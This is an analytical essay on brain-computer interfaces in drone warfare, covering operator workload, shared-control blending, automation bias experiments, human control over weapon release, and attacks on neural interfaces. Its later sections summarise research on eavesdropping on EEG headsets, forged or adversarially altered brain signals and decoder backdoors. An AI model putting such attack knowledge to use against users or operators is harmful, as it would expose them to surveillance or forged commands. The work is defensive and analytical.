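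A faster interface therefore doesn't by itself give people more time to think. The officer who went from 30 targets an hour to 80 shows the pressure to use the saved time on more targets instead. Commanders could resist this pressure by fixing the number of machines per operator, or a minimum time per decision, before the new interface arrives. They would then have to accept fewer strikes than the technology allowed, or more staff than it required.

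The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the machines need help one at a time and at regular intervals. In combat, a single event may make them all need help at once. If an operator has seven drones and each takes 10 seconds, the last waits a minute. Cutting the time per drone to 5 seconds reduces that wait to 30 seconds, but if the operator also takes on more drones, for a total of 13, the last one again waits a minute.

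Operators supervising several machines need time to remember what each one was doing, and they may not notice when one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included these delays in a simulation of one operator with several drones. The delays cut the predicted number of drones the operator could control by up to 67%, enough to reduce 13 to four, mostly because operators lost track of the situation.

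Fighter pilots can control fewer drones because they must also fly their own aircraft. If a pilot can give only a fifth of their attention to the drones, the fan-out of seven falls to 1.4 and the fan-out of 13 to 2.6. Halving the interaction time would then let the pilot control two drones instead of one. In 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall assumed two collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) per fighter for planning, which suggests that the Air Force did not expect its pilots to control large groups.

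In the formula, better autonomy raises the number of machines one operator can manage, just as a faster interface does. Doubling the neglect time from 60 seconds to 120, with interactions still at 10 seconds, also gives 13 machines. The operator still has 10 seconds for each drone, but every drone acts for two minutes without attention. That may be fine for a drone photographing a road, but if the drone can attack, the whole engagement might take place in that time.

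The operator can also command a group as if it were one machine. The US Army calls its plans for mixed units of soldiers and robots human-machine integration, which RAND studied in 2025. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examined exercises from an earlier DARPA programme at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in which one person directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles. The commander gave the swarm tactics to carry out instead of driving individual vehicles. Physiological sensors indicated that the commander's workload often exceeded the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time. The result shows that one person can direct 100 machines towards a goal, but not that the person could have judged 100 separate requests to fire.

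The American military plans to use more uncrewed systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for the Pentagon to nominate a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command still needs authorisation from Congress. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and on a large scale. If it succeeds, the number of machines will grow much faster than the number of people trained to watch them.

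### Where a neural interface would fit

An active BCI would replace the touchscreen, keyboard, voice command or stick that the operator uses to enter an order. It would shorten the part of the interaction that comes after the decision, so its benefit depends on how long that part takes now. In the example with 6 seconds of menus, a good BCI could save most of that time, but so could a better menu. If the operator instead thinks for 8 seconds and speaks for 2, even an instantaneous BCI would save only 2 seconds. The fan-out would rise from 7 to 8.5, enough for one extra drone.

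The gain would be even smaller at a targeting desk. If an officer spends 45 seconds on each target, including one second to click, replacing the click with a brain signal would save about 2% of that time.

The case for a brain-computer interface is stronger in a fighter cockpit, where the pilot's hands are already busy and voice commands compete with the radio. But pilots move too much for an EEG cap to work well. An implant would require brain surgery, and the F-22 pilot did the same task in October without one.

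A reactive BCI could be used earlier in Maven, at the second step, where the analyst accepts or discards the software's marks. The analyst would watch a rapid stream of images, as in DARPA's sentry test, and the decoder's detections would replace the analyst's deliberate acceptance. That would be dangerous if later staff treated the detections as confirmed identifications.

A passive BCI that monitored an operator's workload could help set the number of machines the operator controls from minute to minute. It could also lead a commander to add drones whenever an operator seemed to have spare capacity, keeping every operator close to the limit.

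An active BCI would change human control most at weapon release, where it would also add least to the number of machines one operator can handle. Pressing a guarded switch takes a fraction of a second and requires a separate physical act after the decision to fire. A designer could keep that switch and let the BCI handle everything else, which would make each shot a few tenths of a second slower than firing through the BCI.

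## Who decides when operator and machine share control

When a drone flies itself to a place its operator chose, it is fairly clear who decided what. It is much less clear when software corrects the operator's steering, completes a half-decoded command or recommends a target, because the final action comes partly from the person and partly from the machine. Most research on this comes from laboratories and surveys, in which people steer robots with joysticks or EEG caps, or identify aircraft on a screen. Armed forces already use software that recommends targets, but no brain-controlled weapon is publicly known to be in service.

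### Blending two commands

Roboticists call the arrangement shared autonomy. A common way to combine the two commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here u is the command the craft carries out, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the operator has full control) to 1 (the machine does).

Suppose an operator steers a drone straight ahead, to 0°, while the software calculates a course 40° to the right. If α is 0.75, then u = 0.25 × 0° + 0.75 × 40° = 30°. The drone turns 30° to the right although the operator asked for no turn. To fly straight ahead, the operator would have to steer 120° to the left.

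Even that might not work, because many systems blend velocities instead of angles. If both commands have the same speed, the drone still turns about 30°, but the software contributes a sideways velocity of 0.75 × sin 40°, or about 0.48, times that speed, and the operator can counter with at most 0.25 times that speed. In this example, the operator can no longer hold a straight course once α, the software's share of control, exceeds about 0.61.

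The software often sets α itself. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the machine's share rises with its confidence in its guess at the user's goal, but is capped at 0.8 so that the user always keeps some control. At 0.8, however, the operator in the example could not fly straight. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) warns that users often lose authority when the machine is confident, and that its confidence estimates are noisy. A wrong guess is therefore hardest for the user to resist when the machine is confident in it.

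Shared-control systems also differ in what they do when the operator stops giving input. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition*, a user who gives no input hands control to the robot. In an experiment reported in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the software influenced the direction of a robot arm, but the arm moved only while the user was moving the joystick. If the operator of an armed drone is stunned, distracted or undecided, this design choice could determine whether the drone pauses or attacks.

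Averaging the two commands can also be worse than following either one. If the operator steers 30° left around a tower and the software steers 30° right, the average flies the drone into the tower.

Firing is even harder to blend, because a missile cannot be partly launched. A designer might instead have the system combine the evidence into one score and fire when that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a decoder puts the chance that the operator wants to fire at 30%, while image-recognition software is 95% sure that the object is a tank. With the same weights as before, the combined score is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.79. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would fire, although the operator probably did not want it to. Identifying the object as a tank does not show that the operator has decided to attack it, so a safer rule would require each score to pass its own threshold.

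There are alternatives to blending. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) contrasts direct control, which gives BCI users a lot of agency but is slow and tiring, with goal selection, in which the user picks an objective and the machine carries it out. The F-22 pilot who took control of a YFQ-44A drone used something close to goal selection, through ordinary controls. Another method replaces the person's command only when it would lead to an unsafe state. This works much better for collision avoidance, where people can define "unsafe" in advance, than for targeting.

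### AI copilots for brain-computer interfaces

In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave four EEG users an AI "copilot", according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). One of the four was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned the participants' brain signals into movements, while an AI system with a camera inferred what they were trying to do and helped them do it. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions.

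All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. A review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration*, reports that the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed man could not complete the block task without the copilot, but with it he finished in about six and a half minutes, and his success rate was 93%.

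If the decoder worked equally well in both conditions, all of this improvement came from the copilot. Without the copilot, the paralysed man reached targets at about 26% (1/3.9) of his assisted rate, and the healthy participants at about 48% of theirs. In the block task, the copilot must have done most of the precise positioning, since the decoder alone was not good enough.

The copilot's guess was easy because choosing one of eight known targets takes only three bits of information, far less than steering a cursor to it. A poor signal is therefore enough once the software has the list of targets. Comparing results with the copilot on and off does not show how much of the gain came from guessing the goal and how much from steadier movement. A useful control would be to feed the copilot brain signals recorded during a different task. If it still moved most of the blocks correctly, the user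 was contributing very little.

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes a similar separation, in which researchers keep the decoded brain signals the same, vary the assistance, and see what changes. They could also withdraw the assistance gradually. Without such tests, a better score might hide a loss of control by the user.

The review that reported the copilot's gains lists unknown targets and changing conditions among the problems for future work, and both are common on a battlefield. The operator may also want something outside the software's options. A copilot that predicts a drone will approach one of two buildings may treat a course between them as a poorly steered attempt to reach the nearer one.

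The problem could grow as the software adapts to its user. Nagarajan uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for assistance that keeps improving a short-term measure, such as speed or quick acceptance, while something the user cares about more gets worse. For example, a busy drone operator might accept suggestions without reading them. Software that counted quick acceptance as success would then ask for confirmation less often, and its measured performance would improve. Training can create a similar loop. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a robot carries out a blend of its own command and a person's correction, then learns from the result. Drones trained this way would learn partly from their own earlier behaviour.

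### Accepting the machine's answer

A person with a veto can fail to use it because the machine's answer seems good enough. This automation bias can occur without a BCI or any blending of human and machine control.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly hidden features belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

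The estimated probability that people switched after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. But switching measures reliance, not error, since half the advice was correct and someone who was guessing had good reason to take it. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI.

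In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original sample. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
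| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most relevant to a commander. When the AI was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. Members of the public scored barely better than chance during practice, so many may have had little confidence in their own answers, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

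The last row is doubtful evidence that both groups often distrusted good advice, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret it. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds overall. At that rate, they would have received advice in about 520 easier rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

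The lower rate among cadets is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets took part three years later than the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were also not under fire, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice a threat the AI had missed. Kahn and colleagues add that good individual judgement won't help if an army's procedures direct its staff to trust the software too much.

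Other experiments have found much more deference. Kamienski cites work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. The tasks were different, so the gap between 8% and 80% does not measure the effect of a West Point education. The order of the answers may partly explain the gap, since people in the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. Maven reverses that order, marking an object first and then having an analyst accept or discard the mark.

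Operators have both accepted wrong identifications from machines and rejected correct ones. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, Patriot air-defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft and the operators did not correct them. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Operators need a way to tell when the machine is wrong, because telling them to distrust machines would not have saved the airliner.

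### Losing the last chance to cancel

A person who has started to prepare a movement can still cancel it, but only until a certain point. Before a spontaneous movement, an EEG cap can often detect a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used it to find out how late people can stop. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes their experiment as a game against a brain-computer interface. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers trained a decoder on recordings from this phase to recognise the readiness potential, and the decoder then switched on the red light when it predicted a movement.

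People could usually cancel if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came on later, they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions* reports an earlier estimate, by Matsuhashi and Hallett, of about 130 milliseconds. Both figures include the time needed to notice and react to a signal, so someone who changes their mind without a signal might be able to stop slightly later.

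Suppose a weapon fires as soon as a decoder detects that the operator is preparing to pull the trigger, 500 milliseconds before the finger would have moved. For the first 300 of those milliseconds, the operator could still have responded to a stop signal, such as a colleague shouting that the target was friendly. If an operator prepares 100 shots and calls off ten, a trigger that waits for the finger fires 90 times, but one that responds to preparation fires all 100, even if its decoder is perfect.

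Firing at the point of no return, 200 milliseconds before the movement, cannot reliably keep both most of the speed and all of the control. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* explains that the point varies from one attempt to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed. The paper concludes that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way".

Muscles provide a further safeguard that a BCI would bypass. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* notes that people sometimes stop successfully even after their muscles are active, as long as the activity stays below a certain level. A trigger that needs a firm pull preserves this late chance to stop, but a decoder that reads the motor cortex would remove it.

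These experiments involve pressing a button for points, which is very different from deciding to kill someone. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that recent studies did not find the readiness potential before more deliberate choices. That weakens any claim that the brain settles moral decisions before the person is aware of them. It is also a problem for anyone hoping to build a faster trigger, because the signal might appear before an operator's twitch but not before a carefully considered decision to fire.

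The lost 300 milliseconds matter more if no one can stop the weapon after it is fired. No one can recall a bullet, but the operator of a missile that can still change course in flight may have several more seconds to divert it.

### Whether the action feels like one's own

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing and controlling an action. Collier and colleagues measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The software's share of control was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the participants did not know which. As the software's share increased, the arm took a shorter path, but participants were less likely to agree that the arm moved as they wanted or that they were controlling it.

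The participants could usually tell when the software's share of control had changed by 0.2, but most did not notice a change of 0.1. Operators might therefore not notice an assistant that took over in small steps. People who were given a dial to set the share themselves left it alone in two-thirds of the trials. Having to operate the dial and the arm at the same time may have discouraged them, and a drone operator would be busier.

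The researchers suggest monitoring the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement. In the earlier drone example, this angle is 30°. A display could warn the operator when the angle stays large, which would be more useful than a general assurance that the human is in control.

The evidence from BCIs is weaker. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, had 30 healthy people control simulated kitchen robots with EEG and, in some conditions, an eye tracker. At the lowest level of automation, users steered the robot and chose each action. At the middle level they picked destinations and actions, and at the highest they chose only a meal and a drink. Full automation clearly reduced their workload. The level of automation had a barely significant effect on positive feelings of agency (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed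 significantly, and feelings of helplessness did not change. The study is too small to rule out a real difference, but it does not support a simple rule that more automation makes BCI users feel less in control.

Stimulation may be more disturbing. Kamienski notes that some patients with deep brain stimulation have said they felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll". They were not soldiers, and most were presumably describing life with the device rather than a single decision. Still, a soldier whose interface both reads and stimulates the brain might reasonably wonder where a sudden urge to fire came from.

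A feeling of control is also unreliable evidence of actual control. Collier and colleagues cite studies in which more automation increased people's sense of agency. A user who sees the drone go where it should might take credit for a good copilot's work. After a mistaken attack, the same person might sincerely blame the machine for their own decision. Investigators would need a time-stamped record of the decoded command, the software's command and the value of α. This record would show what the operator and the software each contributed to the movement, but not what the operator intended, which a criminal court might also need to know.

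### The case for a closer link

The best argument for BCIs is that human control is in danger because the connection between people and machines is too slow. An operator limited to hands, eyes and voice may know exactly what a swarm should do but have time to send only a crude order. With a faster connection, the operator could tell one group of drones to search a valley, another to stay away from a village and a third to hold fire until someone had checked a vehicle, leaving less for the software to infer.

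RAND's 2020 assessment suggested that BCIs might become the only way for people to stay effectively involved in military decisions made at machine speed. Afina also thinks an interface with a built-in fail-safe could increase human control over urgent decisions.

The argument is sound if the channel is the limit. Suppose an operator directs 20 drones and can send 10 bits a second, roughly what a person manages with a mouse. Over ten seconds, that is 100 bits, or five per drone, enough to choose among 32 options for each. An EEG cap at one bit a second would provide only half a bit per drone, so today's non-surgical BCIs would make the limit worse. The best implants match a mouse, so they would help mainly when the operator's hands were busy. Faster implants may be limited by how quickly people form intentions. Commanders might also use any extra capacity to assign more drones to each operator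 instead of giving each drone fuller instructions.

Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that a pilot supervising a drone from a nearby aircraft avoids the delay of a few seconds that comes with controlling it by satellite from another continent. If a civilian walks into the target area, those seconds could be enough to call off or divert an attack. The shorter data link is also harder to jam.

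A nearby pilot has the advantage of avoiding the satellite delay, with or without a BCI. If the satellite link adds two seconds and a BCI saves a fifth of a second, moving the supervisor closer saves ten times as much time as adding a BCI. A remote crew also has advantages, since its members can divide the work, consult a legal adviser, and concentrate on supervising without having to stay alive in their own aircraft. A nearby pilot is probably the better supervisor when the situation changes in the last few seconds, and a remote crew when the hard part is working out who the target is.

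Enemark opposes what he calls "cyborg-drone warfare", though he accepts that a BCI could help a pilot stop a mistaken attack sooner, for instance on an airliner that the AI had classified as a threat. His main worry about control is that the interface would also send the AI's data straight into the pilot's brain. The pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, so overriding it would no longer make sense to them. He borrows Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's image of such a soldier as a minotaur, a human body directed by a non-human head.

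No experiment has shown this kind of merging, and no existing interface can send a detailed picture of a battle into the brain. The objection applies much less to a one-way device. A BCI that could only halt an attack would keep most of the speed that Enemark sees as its benefit. Its errors would usually be safer, since a false signal would cancel a justified attack instead of starting an unjustified one. But a false halt could cause the loss of a ship defending itself against a missile.

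### What meaningful human control requires

The standard that weapons with autonomous functions should meet is usually called "meaningful human control", though not all governments use the term. Enemark notes that American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and British policy for "context-appropriate human involvement". In Enemark's account, a person must take part in selecting and attacking targets, have time to override the AI before it causes unintended harm, and be able to bear responsibility for the result.

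Having a person sign off at the end of the process is therefore not enough. That person needs some information from outside the software's recommendation, enough time to think about it, and a stop command that works. With a BCI, the system must also be able to distinguish a decision from a passing thought, a reflex, or a movement the operator began to prepare and then abandoned.

Several designs could help:

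| Design | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator identifies the target before seeing the software's answer | Independent judgement | Takes longer, and needs a separate source of information |
| A physical switch confirms each attack | The chance to reconsider | Pressing it can become a habit |
| The BCI can halt an attack but not start one | Time to intervene | A false halt can be dangerous in self-defence |
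| A display shows how far the craft departs from the operator's command | Awareness of who is steering | A busy operator may ignore it |
| Commanders limit the area, duration and types of target in advance | Control when events are too fast for a person | Covers only situations that someone foresaw |

Nagarajan would vary the amount of checking with the risk. When the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, the software acts at once. When the intention is less clear, the software offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation. When a mistake would be serious, it waits for explicit confirmation or returns control to the user. For a drone, this could mean that the BCI steers the camera freely but never releases a weapon by itself.

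A confirming action works best if it does not fail for the same reasons as the decoder. The four-command interface described earlier made about two wrong commands a minute. If, in the worst case, all of them were orders to fire, and the operator accidentally pressed a separate confirming switch during one in a thousand, the weapon would fire by mistake about once in eight hours instead of twice a minute. A second signal from the same EEG cap would offer much less protection, because one turn of the head could disturb both signals.

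The system of Douglas and colleagues partly keeps the decision with the user. It acted on a brain signal only after decoding the same choice three times in a row, and then gave the user a moment to cancel by clenching the jaw, which a separate sensor detected. But when the user cancelled, the robot carried out the other of its two options. That is convenient in a kitchen, but a weapon has to treat "cancel" as an instruction to do nothing, even if its software calculates that the operator almost certainly meant the other target.

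Operators also need evidence to check the software's judgment against. An operator who sees only the label "enemy vehicle, 95%" can press the switch deliberately and still be guessing. Showing the original image, its age and any conflicting reports would make the operator's confirmation a much better check. This would take a few more seconds, which a planned strike easily allows. There may not be time when a missile is incoming, and in that case the people who set the system's limits beforehand will have made most of the decision.

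## Enemy interference with the interface and capture of its user

Every safeguard on an operator's decision assumes that the machine is receiving that operator's own signals. An opponent can try to intercept, block or imitate those signals. Researchers' knowledge of such attacks comes from consumer headsets, medical implants and laboratory software. No attack on a soldier's BCI is publicly known, and there are few to attack because military BCIs are still mostly in the laboratory. Data links to uncrewed aircraft are a much more immediate target because armed forces already depend on them.

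### Reading, blocking and forging

An opponent could read a device's data, for instance to learn which soldiers are exhausted. The opponent could also block the device so that its user can't send commands or receive information, or forge signals that make a drone obey an order its operator never gave or make the operator feel a warning about a threat that doesn't exist.

People often call this "brain hacking". Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the term because it also covers propaganda and even techniques people use to improve their own concentration. In a cyberattack, they point out, the attacker breaks into a connected device, not a brain. The device therefore limits what the attacker can do. An EEG cap only records, so someone who took it over could steal data or forge commands to a drone, but could not stimulate the wearer's brain. Losing control of an implant that stimulates the brain is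 more dangerous, though the attacker could act only through the electrodes a surgeon had already placed.

### What researchers have shown

The evidence is strongest for reading the user's brain signals. In *BrainPhone*, Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people speaking and listening to digits while wearing a consumer EEG headset. Their software used the brain signals, without a microphone, to identify 88% of the spoken digits and 86% of the heard ones, where guessing would get 10%. Four electrodes at the left front of the head worked better than all 14. Soldiers read out grid references and radio frequencies, which are also strings of digits.

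A real eavesdropper would do worse, because those figures apply only when the software already knows when somebody said a digit. In continuous recordings, the software found 77% of the utterances and raised 5.6 false alarms a minute. If the errors were independent, it would find and correctly identify every digit of a four-digit code about 21% of the time, and of an eight-digit grid reference about 4% of the time. The participants also sat still and said only digits. The scores come from held-out slices of the recordings, and if slices of the same utterance ended up in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than real eavesdropping. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signal during speech probably came from face muscles, but that can't explain the results for listening.

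In the study by Mandal and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary app that the wearer has installed and that asks for a short prompted recording at the start. They mention Neurable's headphones as a product that such an app could exploit, though they tested only an Emotiv headset. Neurable is also the Air Force's partner in a study of cognitive fitness. Sternstein reports that some scientists fear the ability to monitor soldiers' mental states may outpace the ability to protect the data.

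Much of the evidence on implants is indirect. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 demonstration of a remote attack on an insulin pump, and a survey in which none of seven leading brain interfaces encrypted its data. The survey dates from 2020, before Neuralink had implanted a device in anyone, and some of the seven seem to be research designs. Oxford researchers coined the term "brainjacking" in 2016 for taking unauthorised control of an implant. According to the NATO Association of Canada's *Cognitive Liberty at the Edge*, they listed possible attacks on deep brain stimulators, from draining the battery to altering a patient's mood or perception of pain, but such a list does not show that the attacks would work on patients.

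Researchers have also made decoders misclassify EEG signals by making small, deliberate changes to the signals, in studies cited by *When Certificates Fail* (2026). *NERVE Attacks* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports 17 new attacks on BCI systems and finds that generative AI makes such attacks easier for non-experts. The study's categories include forged brain signals, replayed recordings and hidden backdoors. The group's first study, in 2022, found more than 300 vulnerabilities, according to Madhavapeddy's note *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). Neither number measures how many of these weaknesses an enemy could exploit against a soldier in the field.

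The most alarming possibilities are still conjecture. In RAND's 2018 exercise, a "red team" looked for ways an enemy could exploit BCIs. Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, suggest that a hacker might one day use an implant to cause emotional distress or even make a soldier fire on friendly troops. They consider such control technically difficult in the near term.

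### The capability-vulnerability paradox

Binnendijk and colleagues warn of a "capability-vulnerability paradox", in which a new advantage brings a new weakness. As a force comes to rely more on a link, an enemy gains more by attacking it.

In an earlier example, a BCI let an operator who could handle seven drones take on an eighth. Suppose the operator then stops practising with ordinary controls and can manage only four when the BCI fails. That is three fewer than before, for a gain of one when the BCI works, so the BCI lowers the average number of drones the operator can handle if the enemy can disable it more than a quarter of the time. If the operator keeps in practice and can still handle seven without the BCI, it never lowers that number. But a commander who relies on having eight might neglect that practice, and an enemy who noticed would have more reason to invest in jamming.

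The red team worried that an enemy could jam the very weak electrical signals a BCI must detect, and one member noted that even small Russian units have electronic warfare equipment. A shielded helmet might help, but it could be heavy and restrict the soldier's view. The radio link to the drone is probably an easier target, since its receiver has to pick up signals from a distance, and jamming it would also cut off an operator using a joystick. A BCI therefore adds less to the danger of jamming than the paradox might suggest, but it does add a vulnerable decoder and a stream of data about the soldier's mental state.

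HSToday applies the paradox to nuclear command. It argues that modernising command systems with AI has created new ways to attack the thinking of the people who run them, which raises the risk of nuclear miscalculation. BCIs in nuclear command are only a possibility so far.

### When disrupting the link injures people

In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) imagine soldiers from State A who share what they see and hear with armed drones and command them by thought. State B wants to corrupt the data link, but doing so could permanently damage the brain of any BCI user nearby.

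A military communications device is normally a lawful target, and so is the soldier wearing it. But international humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, which was a major reason for the ban on blinding laser weapons. State B might therefore be allowed to shoot the soldiers but not to disable their implants in a way that caused severe brain damage. The attack could also injure medics, wounded soldiers or civilian patients with implants. Harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, though lawyers disagree about whether this rule also protects wounded combatants. Lubell and Al-Khateeb conclude that an attacker should review all foreseeable effects beforehand.

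Whether the problem arises depends on the device. Jamming a cap that only records brain activity should stop it working, but jamming an implant that stimulates the brain could plausibly cause brain damage. State B may not know which kind its enemy uses. If it could jam the drones' receivers instead, it would break the same link without affecting anyone's brain. That option would weigh heavily against attacking the implants, since IHL requires feasible precautions to spare civilians.

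Military lawyers have begun to discuss such attacks. Articles of War, a site run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, published a post in 2026 on how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations against BCIs. The post is part of a series on William Boothby's book *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare*.

An injury through the link could also cause inadvertent escalation. State B might consider its operation ordinary jamming, while State A might see dozens of soldiers with brain damage and conclude that it was facing a new weapon. The cause of the injuries also might not be clear. In 2020 Binnendijk and colleagues mentioned suspected attacks on the brains of US government employees in Cuba and China, and the cause of those illnesses was still disputed years later.

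### Surrendering with an implant

IHL protects soldiers who are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). Soldiers usually surrender by laying down their weapons, but they cannot do this with an implant. In another of Lubell and Al-Khateeb's scenarios, State B captures a soldier with an implant and cannot tell whether it is still sending information to headquarters, or whether the soldier could use it to launch a strike.

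A soldier's implant could keep transmitting without any intent to deceive, for instance while the soldier was unconscious. But a soldier who faked surrender and then silently directed an attack through an implant would be committing perfidy, the war crime of betraying an enemy's trust in the protections of IHL. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that if BCIs became common, troops might suspect everyone who surrendered of having an active one and stop granting protection. Soldiers without implants could then die as a result.

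Today's devices make this scenario unlikely. A captor can take off an EEG cap, and the man with ALS whose implant decodes his speech needs carers to connect his equipment every day. A future wireless implant would have to run on very little power, as the safety limit is 15 milliwatts according to the survey that Schroder and colleagues cite. Continuous video would probably need a relay nearby, which captors could find and remove. A short coded order to strike might travel further, so the power limit does not rule out the worst case.

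Captors who are unsure also have better options than denying a prisoner protection. They can search the prisoner, move them away from anything worth attacking, or hold them in a room that blocks radio signals. Suspicion alone does not entitle anyone to kill a prisoner. The harder case comes before capture, when a soldier 200 metres away raises their hands and the troops watching have a few seconds to decide whether to trust the gesture.

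Captured users would need protection from their captors too. A detaining power might try to extract memories or other data through the implant, which could violate the bans on torture and on experimenting on prisoners. Even a well-meaning captor might not be able to provide proper medical care without knowing how the implant worked. Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask whether the captor would have to request this information from the enemy, possibly through the International Committee of the Red Cross.

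### Off switches, encryption and manual control

Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that a surrendering soldier declare the implant and show that it can no longer serve as a weapon. The captors could then check that it was not transmitting, perhaps without being able to read its data. Lubell and Al-Khateeb expect this check to be the hardest part, for security reasons. One check would also not be enough, because the implant could start transmitting an hour later.

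A simpler design would put the transmitter in a unit outside the body, which the soldier could take off and throw down like a rifle. The enemy could see this from a distance, though it would not prove that the soldier had no second transmitter. An unconscious soldier could not remove the unit, so it would also need to stop transmitting automatically, without shutting down any medical function of the implant. Giving captors a remote off switch would be a mistake, because an enemy who learned the signal could use it on soldiers who were still fighting.

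Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require encryption, strong checks on who can change a device's software, and updates that don't involve surgery. They also recommend as few network connections as possible. Encryption would keep an eavesdropper from reading intercepted data, and authentication would let a drone verify which device had sent a command. Neither measure would prevent jamming. They also wouldn't confirm that the soldier had meant the command, because a corrupted decoder could send false orders with valid credentials.

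Encryption would not have stopped the app in *BrainPhone* either, because the headset itself gave the app the data. Mandal and colleagues propose giving apps only a result, such as a focus level, instead of the raw signal, but they have not tested their countermeasures. This would suit a fatigue monitor, since a commander needs little more than a score. Strong access controls also conflict with medical care in captivity, because they would keep out the enemy's doctors as well as its hackers. A separate access mode for basic medical functions could ease that conflict, but it would also give hackers another possible way in.

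Manual control is the best remedy for blocking. Binnendijk and colleagues recommend that units keep secure radios, traditional navigation skills and other means of communicating with their machines. Manual control works only if crews practise it and have no more machines than they can handle without the BCI. It helps much less against forgery, because an operator who would switch to manual control when the link goes dead may not notice that commands are being subtly altered.

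### When a forged command looks deliberate

Suppose that during a tense stand-off an armed drone crosses a border and fires on a patrol. Its operator may have ordered the attack, or the decoder may have misread the operator's brain signals. Someone may have forged the command, or jamming may have blocked the operator's order to turn back. The patrol's government sees the same flight path and explosion in every case, so it may treat an accidental escalation as a deliberate attack.

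A denial would prove little, since a government that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Investigators would need to examine the drone, the decoder and the recordings of the operator's brain activity. *When Certificates Fail* warns that neural interfaces can fail dangerously without any intrusion, so finding no hacker would not show that the operator meant to fire. If investigators did find a hacker in the network, they would still have to establish that the hacker had caused the attack. Sharing the evidence could also expose the system's weaknesses to a rival who might dismiss the files as fabricated.

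Any remotely controlled drone can create this problem. A BCI makes it worse if the only record of the order is a decoder's interpretation of brain activity. A physical firing switch with its own log would provide separate evidence, although the other side would still have to trust the log.

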